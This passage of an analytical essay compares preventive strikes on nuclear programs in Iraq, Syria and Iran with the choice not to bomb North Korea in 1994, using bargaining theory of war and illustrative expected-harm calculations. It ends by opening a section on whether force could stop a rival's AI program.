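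Iraq's leaders then secretly turned to uranium enrichment. Their scientists tried several methods, relying most on electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then largely abandoned as inefficient. Export controls barely covered the equipment. By one widely repeated account from former Iraqi scientists, the program grew from about 400 people to 7,000. Western intelligence missed most of this, and the coalition that bombed Iraq in 1991 did not know what some of the most important buildings were for.

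A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that the raid triggered a "far more focused and determined" effort to get nuclear weapons, and that Iraq was on the threshold of success when the Gulf War interrupted it. That may overstate Iraq's progress, since after ten years it had made little more than a kilogram of enriched uranium, none of it close to weapons grade. Its fastest route to a bomb in 1991 was a crash plan to extract the highly enriched uranium from its research reactor fuel. France had delivered some of that fuel for Osirak, and the Israeli bombing had not damaged it.

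Many officials have taken the opposite view. Dick Cheney, who was defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots in 1991, and Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld later praised the raid. Amos Yadlin, who flew on the mission and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programs "were never fully resumed" after Israel's attacks. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this claim deeply misleading at best because it omits what Iraq did in the 1980s.

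Yadlin's claim is hard to defend for Iraq, but the raid could still have delayed an Iraqi bomb. It closed the plutonium route, and the route Iraq took instead had not produced a bomb a decade later. Whether the raid caused a delay depends on what would have happened at Osirak without it. If France had kept its technicians there and stopped supplying fuel at the first sign of cheating, Iraq might have made very little plutonium. If France had ignored the cheating, as it sometimes did with a good customer, Iraq might have had enough plutonium for a bomb or two by the time it invaded Kuwait.

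The raid was also not the only reason the secret program grew. Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran, a larger country, and might have wanted a bomb anyway. Israel probably gained some years, although nobody can say how many, but lost sight of the program. The Gulf War and the intrusive inspections of 1991 then ended it.

### Israel's strike on Syria, 2007

In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. They showed a gas-graphite reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, and one picture showed a North Korean nuclear official beside the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Syria had not declared the reactor to the IAEA. If its output was similar to Yongbyon's, it could have made about 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for roughly one bomb.

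Syria was probably years from a weapon. Its reactor looked nearly finished but had not started, and neither Israel nor the United States had found a reprocessing plant. North Korea was helping Syria while negotiating with the Bush administration over disabling Yongbyon, so a deal that froze North Korea's own plutonium program would not have stopped it from selling reactor technology. Ashton Carter had feared that North Korea would sell plutonium. A reactor is easier to detect than a plutonium shipment, but it could supply plutonium for years.

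Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that his advisers had studied an air strike and a covert raid. The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because of the missing reprocessing plant. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said the reactor was part of a weapons program. He proposed to expose the reactor, demand that Syria dismantle it, and hold force in reserve.

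Cheney, by then vice president, argued for an American strike. In his memoir he recalled that Bush asked whether anyone in the room agreed with Cheney, and no one raised a hand. The same administration had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist, and more than 150,000 American troops were still in Iraq, which borders Syria.

This decision complicates the usual explanation for American restraint in Korea. In 2007 the target was a single unprotected building in a weak country with nothing like the artillery near Seoul, and the United States still declined to bomb it. American leaders evidently had other reasons to avoid starting a war. But they also had an alternative that Clinton lacked, since an ally was ready to bomb the building and Bush did not try to stop it.

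Israel had more to fear from Syria than from Iraq, because Syria shares a border with Israel and had chemical weapons and missiles that could reach most Israeli cities. Syria therefore supports Park and Kidron's argument better than the other cases they compare with South Korea's refusal to risk war. Still, Syria's missiles would have done much less damage than a North Korean invasion, and Israeli officials thought they could keep Syria from using them.

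Israel's plan depended on secrecy. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had concealed the reactor even from most of his own government, so if Israel struck and said nothing, he could pretend that nothing important had happened. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, and Israel did not publicly admit it until 2018. Assad did not retaliate. His government said the building had no nuclear purpose, then demolished what was left and built another building on the site.

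Clinton could not have given Kim Il Sung the same chance to leave a strike unanswered without backing down in public. In 1994 the world was watching Yongbyon, inspectors were living at the site, and Ashton Carter wanted to accompany the strike with an open warning.

IAEA inspectors who visited the Syrian site in 2008 found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Inspectors have never accounted for the reactor's fuel, perhaps 50 tons of natural uranium. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to build another reactor, and civil war began there within four years of the strike. The strike was still the clearest success of the three cases, because Syria had only one known reactor, relied on foreign builders and had no fuel industry of its own that could easily start again.

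### The attack on Iran in June 2025

Iran's program was much larger than Iraq's or Syria's. Iranian engineers had built thousands of centrifuges and could make more, so no single building was essential. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying. Iran later broke the agreement's limits and began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel.

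*The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At 60 percent, that stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA assumes that a weapon requires about 25 kilograms, so Iran had enough for ten weapons after further enrichment.

Enriching Iran's 60 percent uranium to weapons grade, roughly 90 percent, would have taken little work. Enrichment mostly removes uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has two for every three, and uranium enriched to 90 percent has one for every nine. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes about 4,900 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium, but only about 56 from 60 percent material. Iran had therefore done about 99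 percent of the work. In ideal conditions, 200 centrifuges producing 3 SWU a year each could have enriched enough for one bomb in about five weeks. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon around it.

Israel and the United States said that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, while the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. Both could be true, since Iran could have moved closer to being able to build a weapon without deciding to build one.

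Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound penetrating bombs on the buried plant at Fordow and on Natanz. In twelve days, the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. The locations of all three were known because inspectors had been visiting them.

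For years the United States and Israel had feared Iranian missiles, attacks on shipping in the Gulf, and rockets from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran arms. By 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defenses. Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and then fired on an American base in Qatar after warning of the attack in advance. The attacks on Iran killed about a thousand people. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

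The Arms Control Association, which opposed both attacks on Iran, accepts in *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) that the June 2025 strikes set the program back and halted enrichment to near weapons grade. But key materials and technology survived. The strikes destroyed centrifuges that had already done most of the enrichment needed for weapons-grade uranium. Clinton would have faced a similar problem in June 1994, because the plutonium was already in the spent fuel.

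The strikes also left outsiders knowing much less about the program. Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that the IAEA's board urged Iran in November 2025 to account for its enriched uranium, and that Iran responded by canceling an agreement on how inspections might resume.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning and the inspection did not take place. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

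### The 2026 war and the June memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian negotiators were holding talks. This campaign was much broader. It killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American officials spoke of changing the regime as well as keeping Iran from getting a bomb. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's seaborne oil, and attacked Gulf states that hosted American forces. Thousands of people died, and by November the Pentagon put the American military cost at $48.3 billion.

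Iran held back in 2025 but not in 2026, although it was the weaker side both times. This seems to fit Perry's argument about Yongbyon better than Ashton Carter's. Carter thought leaders who wanted to survive would accept a limited strike, and in 2025 Iran's leaders more or less did. Once the attackers had killed the head of the government, holding back would no longer have made his successors much safer. In 1994 North Korea's leaders would have had to guess within hours which kind of attack they were facing.

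The second campaign added little to the damage the first had done to the nuclear program. The Arms Control Association judged that it left the program's status fundamentally unchanged. Most of what bombs could easily destroy was already in ruins, and the remaining problem was uranium in tunnels.

Pakistan brokered a first ceasefire in April and then a fourteen-paragraph memorandum, which the two presidents signed on 17 June. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out the nuclear terms. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum. They left enrichment to a final agreement, which they were to negotiate within 60 days unless both agreed to an extension.

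In return, the United States committed to ending all its sanctions on Iran. But American officials told journalists that the draft would waive the sanctions without ending them permanently, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The Agreed Framework had left similar room for disagreement about what "normal" relations required.

Vice President JD Vance said the 60 days would end on 17 August, according to Xinhua's *Key takeaways from Vance on U.S.-Iran peace deal* (2026). The ceasefire did not last that long. At the end of June the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. On 10 July Trump said the ceasefire was over but talks would continue, as Abdalla (2026) reports in *Trump says US will keep talking to Iran but ceasefire is over*. The two sides had not reached a final agreement by the end of August.

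After two bombing campaigns, the United States was bargaining over the uranium it had failed to destroy. Gallucci had expected a similar outcome in Korea. The bombing may have improved the American position in one respect, because Iran could no longer offer to give up the plants it had lost. But Iran had gained new leverage from the strait, and the inspectors were gone.

### Where the Iranian case stood in December 2026

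In September Iran offered to reopen the strait and start nuclear talks if seven conditions were met. The United States accepted some of them, and in October Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, called the answer "INADEQUATE". Meanwhile, American planners were considering new strikes, and one option was a very large bomb that explodes above the ground. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026) says such a bomb would probably do little damage to Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried nuclear site that Trump had threatened to hit.

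Trump's party lost the congressional elections on 3 November, and Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war". Trump defended the bombing and told reporters he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer". On 12 November he said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to work on domestic issues instead.

The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran keeps its most enriched uranium, and asked for access as soon as possible. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that inspectors worry that Iran will move the uranium to the Isfahan enrichment plant, which they have never been able to visit. If that plant works, it would not have to be large, because the uranium needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. But the traffic could equally mean repairs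 or efforts to protect the stock from another attack.

Neither side has moved much since. Rezaei said in November that the enriched uranium would not leave Iran (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In early December he called the seven conditions non-negotiable, while the US Navy continued to blockade Iranian ports and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). On 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3 percent ceiling on enrichment, saying that no binding treaty sets one (Press TV, *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment*, 2026).

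It is too early to say whether the attacks on Iran worked. As of December 2026, eighteen months after the first bombs, Iran has not tested a nuclear weapon, and rebuilding its main plants could take years. A supporter of the strikes can fairly say that Iran might have had a bomb by now without them. But inspectors can no longer tell whether Iran has started turning its 60 percent uranium into weapons material, as they could before June 2025.

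### What the statistics add

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns across every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck, or seriously considered striking, another's nuclear facilities. The plan to bomb Yongbyon counts as a strike that was seriously considered.

Countries were more likely to attack a nuclear program when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. One sign of this was a history of violent conflict between the two countries. Its estimated effect was 2.845 (standard error 1.006), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very unlikely to be zero but its size is uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure. This rules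 out a calculation error but does not test whether the result holds under different assumptions.

More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no support for the view that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. They concluded that governments accept severe consequences when they see a serious enough threat. This seems to contradict what Perry and Clinton said about 1994, when the expected toll of a war weighed heavily on both.

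The statistical result can be reconciled with the Korean history. An average over sixty years is a poor guide to an extreme case, and few countries have ever been able to threaten an attacker's ally as North Korea could threaten South Korea. Broad measures of military strength would also miss how close North Korea's army was to Seoul, which was what made it dangerous. Fear of retaliation might also matter mostly in the final decision to attack. The Pentagon still drew up a plan, but this fear helped keep Perry from recommending it.

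Iran's recent history also suggests that retaliation matters. Israel and the United States discussed bombing Iran for some twenty years but bombed it openly only after Hezbollah and Iran's air defenses had become much weaker. However, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent was also growing, so the timing does not show whether they acted because attacking had become less risky or because the nuclear threat had increased.

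*Attacking the Atom*, a companion study by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examined whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. They applied both lines of research to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (2012). Delay is much harder to measure than the decision to attack, because it requires a guess about how fast the program would have moved without the bombing. For Osirak, reasonable guesses differ enough that the strike could count as either a success or a failure.

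There are also very few cases, and attackers choose which programs to bomb. Israel hit Osirak and the Syrian reactor partly because each was a single exposed building that had not started running. Success against such targets would not show that bombs could stop a program like Iran's, with its own engineers and a hidden stock of uranium. The effect of wartime bombing is also hard to isolate, because invasion, defeat or inspections may do more to end a program. The 2010 study's data end in 2000, before the Syrian and Iranian cases.

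North Korea's nuclear program in 1994 was somewhere between Syria's and Iran's. Its plants were above ground at one known site, like Syria's reactor, but its engineers could rebuild them without foreign help, and the country might already have hidden some of its plutonium.

| | North Korea, 1994 | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Yongbyon complex (planned) | One French-built reactor | One reactor built with North Korean help | Enrichment plants; in 2026 also the leadership and armed forces |
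| Stage reached | Plutonium for five or six bombs in spent fuel; perhaps one or two more bombs' worth separated | Reactor not started; no bomb design | Reactor nearly finished; no known reprocessing plant | Uranium for ten bombs, about 99 percent of the enrichment done |
| What the attacker did not know | Where any separated plutonium was | Whether Iraq meant to build a bomb | Where the plutonium would be extracted | Location of a fourth plant; later, the state of the uranium |
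| Retaliation feared | Invasion of the South, shelling of Seoul | Small; mainly diplomatic costs | Missiles, possibly chemical | Missiles, Hezbollah, attacks on shipping |
| Retaliation received | None, since no strike took place | None | None | Limited in 2025; regional war and closure of the strait in 2026 |
| Afterward | Eight-year freeze, then a nuclear test in 2006 | Larger secret program, ended by war and inspections in 1991 | No known attempt to rebuild | Main plants wrecked, uranium unverified, no final deal by December 2026 |

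## Why the stronger side bargained

The United States could have bombed Yongbyon in 1994, and its generals expected to win any war that followed, but it bargained instead. Israel, and later the United States, bombed nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Political scientists often analyze such choices as a negotiation between two sides that could fight but would both suffer losses if they did.

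### Winning a war and affording one

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the idea with two players dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that leaves each at least $31.

The same reasoning applies when one side is stronger. The stronger side's chance of winning is *p*, and the losses each side would suffer from war, as shares of what is at stake, are *a* for the stronger side and *b* for the weaker. Both sides prefer peace to war whenever the stronger side's share of the settlement is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Because losses are measured relative to the stakes, a given number of deaths is a larger loss for a government that has little to gain.

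Primacy, the capacity to win a war, means a high *p*. Winning with acceptable losses also requires a low *a*. Suppose the United States had a 95 percent chance of winning a war over something it valued at 100, and its losses in the war would equal 60 on the same scale. Fighting would then be worth 35 (95 minus 60), so the United States would prefer any settlement worth more than 35 to a war it was almost certain to win.

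In 1994, North Korea could do little to change *p*, the chance that the United States would win a war, but its army near Seoul made *a*, the harm the war would do to the American side, very large. A few nuclear weapons would have had the same effect. General Luck thought that one or two bombs would increase the number of deaths but would not change who won.

If both sides lose by fighting, there should always be a deal that both prefer. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. One is that each side knows things about itself that the other does not, and has a reason to lie about them. North Korea would have threatened to retaliate for a strike whether or not it meant to, so Perry and Ashton Carter could not use the threat to settle their argument over whether North Korea was bluffing.

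The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot credibly promise to keep it. In Fearon's model, a first-strike advantage creates such a problem, and leaves no peaceful settlement stable, if attacking first improves a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. He thought first-strike advantages were rarely that large, but that smaller ones made war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. The reinforcements Perry wanted to send in June 1994 carried this danger, since North Korea might have attacked before they arrived.

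### When preventive war pays

Preventive war involves a different commitment problem. A rising state can promise to behave moderately once it is stronger, but nobody can hold it to that promise when it is able to demand more. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Fearon pointed out that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect an attack.

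His condition can be written as a formula. Let the rising side's chance of winning a war increase from *p*₁ this year to *p*₂ next year and stay there. Let δ be the weight a government gives next year compared with this one, and *c* the declining side's cost of war, measured in years' worth of whatever is in dispute. Attacking now pays if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Attacking is worthwhile for the stronger side only if the power it expects to lose is large compared with the losses from fighting now. For example, if the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the rising side currently has a 10 percent chance of winning, an expected rise to 11 percent never makes attacking worthwhile, however small the losses from war. An expected rise to 15 percent makes it worthwhile if those losses are less than three and a half years' worth of what is in dispute.

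The shift in power also has to be fast. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different kinds of commitment problem. The rising side can keep compensating the other if power shifts slowly, but no concession it can make before a sudden shift would offset what it will be able to take afterward.

In 1994 the coming shift in power was fast but, at first, not very large. The spent fuel held enough plutonium for only a few bombs, and the unfinished reactors, which could have supplied far more, were years from running. The United States therefore had time to try a deal before the largest part of the shift.

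How much North Korea would have gained from a few bombs depends on what it wanted them for, and Cha and Kang (2004) disagree about this in *The Debate over North Korea*. Kang argues that the United States and South Korea had deterred North Korea for fifty years and that nothing had changed, so nuclear weapons would add little to the danger. Cha agrees that they had deterred an invasion, but thinks North Korea could still gain by starting limited, violent crises and bargaining over how they ended. In his view, nuclear weapons would make each crisis more frightening, so North Korea would gain more from it. Ashton Carter had a similar fear, that a nuclear-armed North Korea might scare the United States out of defending the South.

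Powell also explained that a government may start a preventive war because deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. That argument was weaker in Korea because the United States already kept troops there to deter a conventional invasion. A nuclear-armed North Korea would have made deterrence more expensive, but the United States would have spent most of that money even if the North had no nuclear weapons.

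Fearon noticed that a rising state that fears attack can avoid this problem by limiting its own future strength, if it can do so in a way the other side can rely on. European monarchs did something similar when a state that had gained territory let its rivals take some too. The freeze at Yongbyon can be understood as a limit of this kind. North Korea agreed not to make thirty bombs, and inspectors could check, so it did not have to promise to be moderate once it had them.

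Checking matters because most large shifts in power come from decisions to arm, as Debs and Monteiro emphasize in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argue that if a rival can see an arms program perfectly, peace should prevail, because the threat of preventive war deters the program. If the program can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish it in secret, and its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it exists. The 1994 crisis fits the first half of this argument fairly well, because inspectors could see that the rods were still in the pond, so the United States could wait with little risk of surprise. Iran fits less well, since inspectors were visiting its main enrichment plants until the day Israel attacked.

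### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine and which of them matter most. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody in 1994 knew the true values. A score of 100 represents the total harm a second Korean war would do to all the people the American government cared about.

Suppose that a strike has a 40 percent chance of starting the war and a 70 percent chance of permanently keeping North Korea from building a nuclear arsenal. A nuclear-armed North Korea would do 60 units of harm, including the harm from any later wars it made more likely. A deal does 1 unit of harm and has a 50 percent chance of holding, and if it fails, North Korea gets its arsenal.

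- Strike: 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 58
- Deal: 1 + 0.5 × 60 = 31
- Do nothing: 60

On these numbers, the deal is clearly the best option, and the strike is slightly better than doing nothing. Perry ranked the three similarly.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the strike beats the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the strike starts a war | 40% | Below 13% |
| Harm from the war | 100 | Below about 33 |
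| Harm from a nuclear-armed North Korea | 60 | Above 195 |
| Chance that the strike ends the program | 70% | None; a certain success is not enough |
| Chance that the deal holds | 50% | Below 5% |

Changing the estimated chance of war is the easiest way to reverse the result. Someone who believed, as Ashton Carter did, that North Korea was probably bluffing might put that chance at 10 percent. The strike's expected loss would then be 28, slightly less than the deal's. Such a person could agree with Perry about everything else and still reach the opposite conclusion.

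The strike's chance of success matters less than the public debate about bombing suggests. In this example, even a strike certain to end the program would carry an expected harm of 40, because it might start a war. The result is more sensitive to the probabilities if a nuclear-armed North Korea would be as harmful as the war itself. With that harm set at 100, the strike is the better choice if the deal has less than a 31 percent chance of holding, or if the strike has more than an 89 percent chance of ending the program.

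The example leaves out at least two things. A government that tries a deal can still bomb later if the deal fails, which favors trying the deal first. But the target may be harder to hit by then, as it was in 2003, when nobody knew where North Korea kept its enrichment equipment.

### Testing five explanations

Comparing decisions about whether to bomb is one way to test five explanations of American restraint in 1994: the harm North Korea could do to Seoul, South Korea's opposition, doubt that a strike would end the program, the prospect of a deal, and other military commitments. The table counts Syria twice because Israel bombed a building there that the United States had chosen not to bomb.

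| Decision | Bombed? | Heavy retaliation feared? | Ally opposed? | Doubt about finishing the program? | Deal in prospect? | Busy with another war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States on North Korea, 1994 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States on North Korea, 2003 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Washington would not bargain | Yes, Iraq |
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Yes | No | Only afterward | Some | No | No |
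| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Yes | Some | Preferred diplomacy first | Little | Not tried | No |
| United States on Syria, 2007 | No | Little | No, Israel asked for it | Little | Not tried | Yes, Iraq |
| Israel and United States on Iran, 2025 | Yes | Less than before | No | Yes | Talks under way | Israel, in Gaza |

Fear of retaliation fits these cases best. It was high in both Korean decisions, when the United States held back, and lower or falling in all three cases where a government attacked. But it does not explain why Bush would not bomb the Syrian reactor, and Fuhrmann and Kreps found no such pattern in their statistical study of a larger set of cases.

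The 2026 war with Iran is a harder test, because the attackers went ahead and suffered serious retaliation. But a government's decision depends on the retaliation it expects, and Iran's limited response in 2025 may have led the attackers to expect little. If so, they underestimated the risk rather than ignoring it.

The prospect of a deal probably explains why Clinton bargained instead of waiting, as Bush later did, but it does much less to explain why neither president bombed North Korea. If it had been the main reason for restraint in 1994, the United States should have been more willing to bomb in 2003, when the Bush administration was refusing to bargain. It did not bomb then either. In Iran's case, talks did not prevent an attack in 2025 or in 2026.

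The deal may still have mattered a lot in 1994. Perry preferred the risk of war to a nuclear-armed North Korea, and nobody knows what he would have recommended if Kim Il Sung had refused a freeze and begun reprocessing that autumn. In the illustrative calculation, removing the deal makes the strike the better choice, but only narrowly. The comparison with 2003 is imperfect because the Iraq war and the hidden enrichment program had both made bombing less attractive by then.

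Doubt about whether bombing could end a nuclear program helps explain US restraint in Korea. It also roughly fits the attacks on Iraq and Syria, where each target was a single reactor and there was less reason for doubt. It does not explain the attack on Iran, whose program bombs were least likely to end. Governments may attack just to delay a program if they expect their own losses to be small enough. In Korea the doubt mattered because it reduced what the United States could gain by accepting very heavy losses.

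Allied opposition fits the outcomes almost as well as fear of retaliation does, but the two are hard to separate. South Korea opposed a war because it would have suffered most of the damage. Israel favored attacks on Syria and Iran because it feared their programs more than their retaliation. South Korea's opposition therefore explains little that its vulnerability doesn't, though that opposition would have mattered more if Clinton had leaned toward a strike.

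Other military commitments help explain why the United States bargained in 2003 and 2007, when American troops were preparing for war in Iraq or fighting there. Treisman (2004) argues more generally that conceding to one opponent can be rational, despite the usual objection that concessions encourage other challengers, because a government that fights everyone who challenges it may have too few resources left for the opponents who matter most. This was a minor consideration in 1994. The United States had small operations to worry about, including one being considered in Haiti, but no other major war, and the Pentagon planned its forces assuming it might have to fight two regional wars at almost the same time.

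The most reasonable ranking of the reasons the United States bargained in 1994 puts the expected damage from retaliation first, the prospect of a deal second, and doubt about what a strike would achieve third. South Korea's opposition comes fourth because it mostly reflected the first reason, and other commitments come last. Only the expected damage from retaliation fits both the restraint in Korea and most of the attacks elsewhere. Six decisions are too few to prove any of this, especially since some of the governments were learning from the others.

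### Why a weak state resists a strong one

The destruction a war would have caused explains why the United States did not bomb Yongbyon, but not why North Korea refused American demands for two years before the freeze. North Korea was poor, had almost no allies, and was much weaker than the United States, so it might have been expected to give in.

In practice, weak states often refuse. The political scientists Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro cite a review of 15 prominent cases in which the United States threatened force to change another government's behavior. The review found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. It may understate how often threats work, since a threat that works quickly and quietly is less likely to become a prominent case.

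*Commitment Problems and Compellent Threats*, a Belfer Center notice of an early presentation of research by the political scientist Todd Sechser, suggests that great powers may be at a disadvantage when they threaten weaker states. Sechser proposes that a weak state may resist even a modest demand because the strong state is powerful enough to come back for more, even if it promises not to.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that a state that gives in to a threat looks easy to push around, which may invite further threats. The stronger state should take this harm to the other's reputation into account when it decides what to demand, and can compensate for it by asking for less or by offering something in return. But strong states tend to misjudge how much compensation is needed.

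In 1939, for example, Stalin demanded islands and a naval base from Finland to protect Leningrad, and he expected such a small country to give way. Fearon notes that the Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use those gains to press for more. The Soviet Union won the war that followed and took more territory than it had first demanded, but as many as 127,000 of its soldiers died, according to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*.

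In that chapter Sechser adds that strength also tempts governments to demand too much. Fearon's model can illustrate this. Suppose the stronger side can make one demand, and the weaker side's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from zero to 40 percent of what is at stake. If war would cost the stronger side 32 percent of the stakes, its best demand carries a 10 percent risk of being refused and leading to war. If war would cost it only 8 percent, its best demand is larger and the risk is 40 percent.

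North Korea had specific reasons to expect further demands even if Washington wanted to make a final one, because Washington did not control everyone who could add to it. On 29 December 1993, North Korea agreed with American negotiators to accept inspections limited to showing that it was not diverting fuel. The Americans left the details to the IAEA, which sent a longer list on 10 January. One State Department official told Sigal that the United States had become "a prisoner of the IAEA". South Korea then insisted that the two Koreas exchange envoys before it would cancel its military exercise, although the agreement mentioned only renewed talks about an exchange.

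In March 1994, North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples that were on the list it had accepted in February, so changing demands were not the only cause of the dispute. But a government that already expected its opponents to keep asking for more would have found plenty of evidence that spring.

In the bargain that worked, the United States did roughly what Sechser recommends. It asked for less, by putting off the question of past plutonium production, and compensated North Korea for the freeze. Jimmy Carter's visit also reduced the damage to North Korea's reputation. Sechser's account also fits 2001, when the Bush administration wanted to discuss North Korea's conventional army as well. North Korea could see this as the next demand in a series.

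A threat also needs a believable promise not to punish the other side if it complies, because otherwise the weaker state has no reason to comply. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul and his coauthors, argues that power makes threats more credible and promises of restraint less so. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, likewise argues that tougher threats are not enough to get results. Cebul and his coauthors tested their argument by asking Americans how they would respond to an imaginary dispute with China. The answers are useful evidence of how people react to a powerful rival, but only indirect evidence of how Kim Il Sung did.

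North Korea drew a more vivid lesson from Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003, and NATO helped rebels overthrow him eight years later. North Korea said he had been "tricked into disarmament" (Litwak, *Preventing North Korea's Nuclear Breakout*, 2017). The killing of Iran's leader in 2026, while his diplomats were negotiating, can only have strengthened that belief.

Sechser's argument fits Korea and Iran, where the United States made demands and the weaker state resisted. It explains little about the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, because Israel destroyed them without first making a final demand that either government could have accepted to avoid the attack.

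### Did the freeze only postpone the problem?

A temporary freeze might seem to have solved nothing if the danger was that North Korea would break its word once it was strong enough. North Korea kept the means to make plutonium and had a bomb by 2006. On this view, the United States gave up its best chance to use force and later faced the same choice on worse terms.

The objection is partly right, because the freeze stopped one source of North Korea's future strength but not uranium enrichment. The agreement also depended on its largest steps coming last. Fearon suggested in a footnote that two sides can avoid war over something that brings power if they can hand it over in pieces small enough that no single one changes the balance very much. Canisters of fuel could leave the country one shipment at a time. But once the rods and the reprocessing plant were gone, North Korea would have lost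 nearly all its leverage and would have had to trust the United States not to exploit that. The last stages therefore had their own commitment problem, this time because the United States' promises were in doubt.

But delay has value. Suppose the 60 units of harm from a nuclear-armed North Korea in the earlier example would have built up evenly over 25 years. An eight-year delay would remove about a third of that harm, leaving 41 units. The total for a deal that was certain to collapse after eight years would then be 42, including what the United States gave up to get it, compared with 58 for the strike. If a failed strike also delayed the program by eight years, the strike's total would still be about 52. On these assumptions, signing the agreement would have been right even if the United States had known it would fail.

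That conclusion depends on how harmful the delayed arsenal turned out to be. If waiting made an eventual nuclear war much more likely, the benefit of bargaining could disappear. But the freeze does not seem to have left North Korea with a larger arsenal than it would otherwise have had, because the two big reactors never ran.

Litwak, who worked on nonproliferation in Clinton's White House, defends delay for another reason. North Korea's nuclear program was moving quickly, while any change in its government was likely to be slow and impossible to schedule. A freeze gave the government more time to change before the nuclear program was complete. In 2018 he again argued for a freeze, saying that if North Korea would not give up all its warheads, it was better for it to have 20 than 100.

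The political change has not happened so far. Kim Il Sung's grandson rules North Korea more than thirty years after the crisis, and by some estimates his arsenal is near or above the larger of Litwak's two numbers. Delay was worth having, but Washington needed to use the time to finish the deal or replace it with a better one.

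## Whether a leading AI power could stop a rival's program by force

Some strategists expect governments to face a choice like Clinton's over artificial intelligence. Companies train the most capable AI models by running an enormous calculation on many thousands of specialized chips in a data center. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The United States has the most computing power, and China is its closest rival. Each has reason to fear that the other will be first to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

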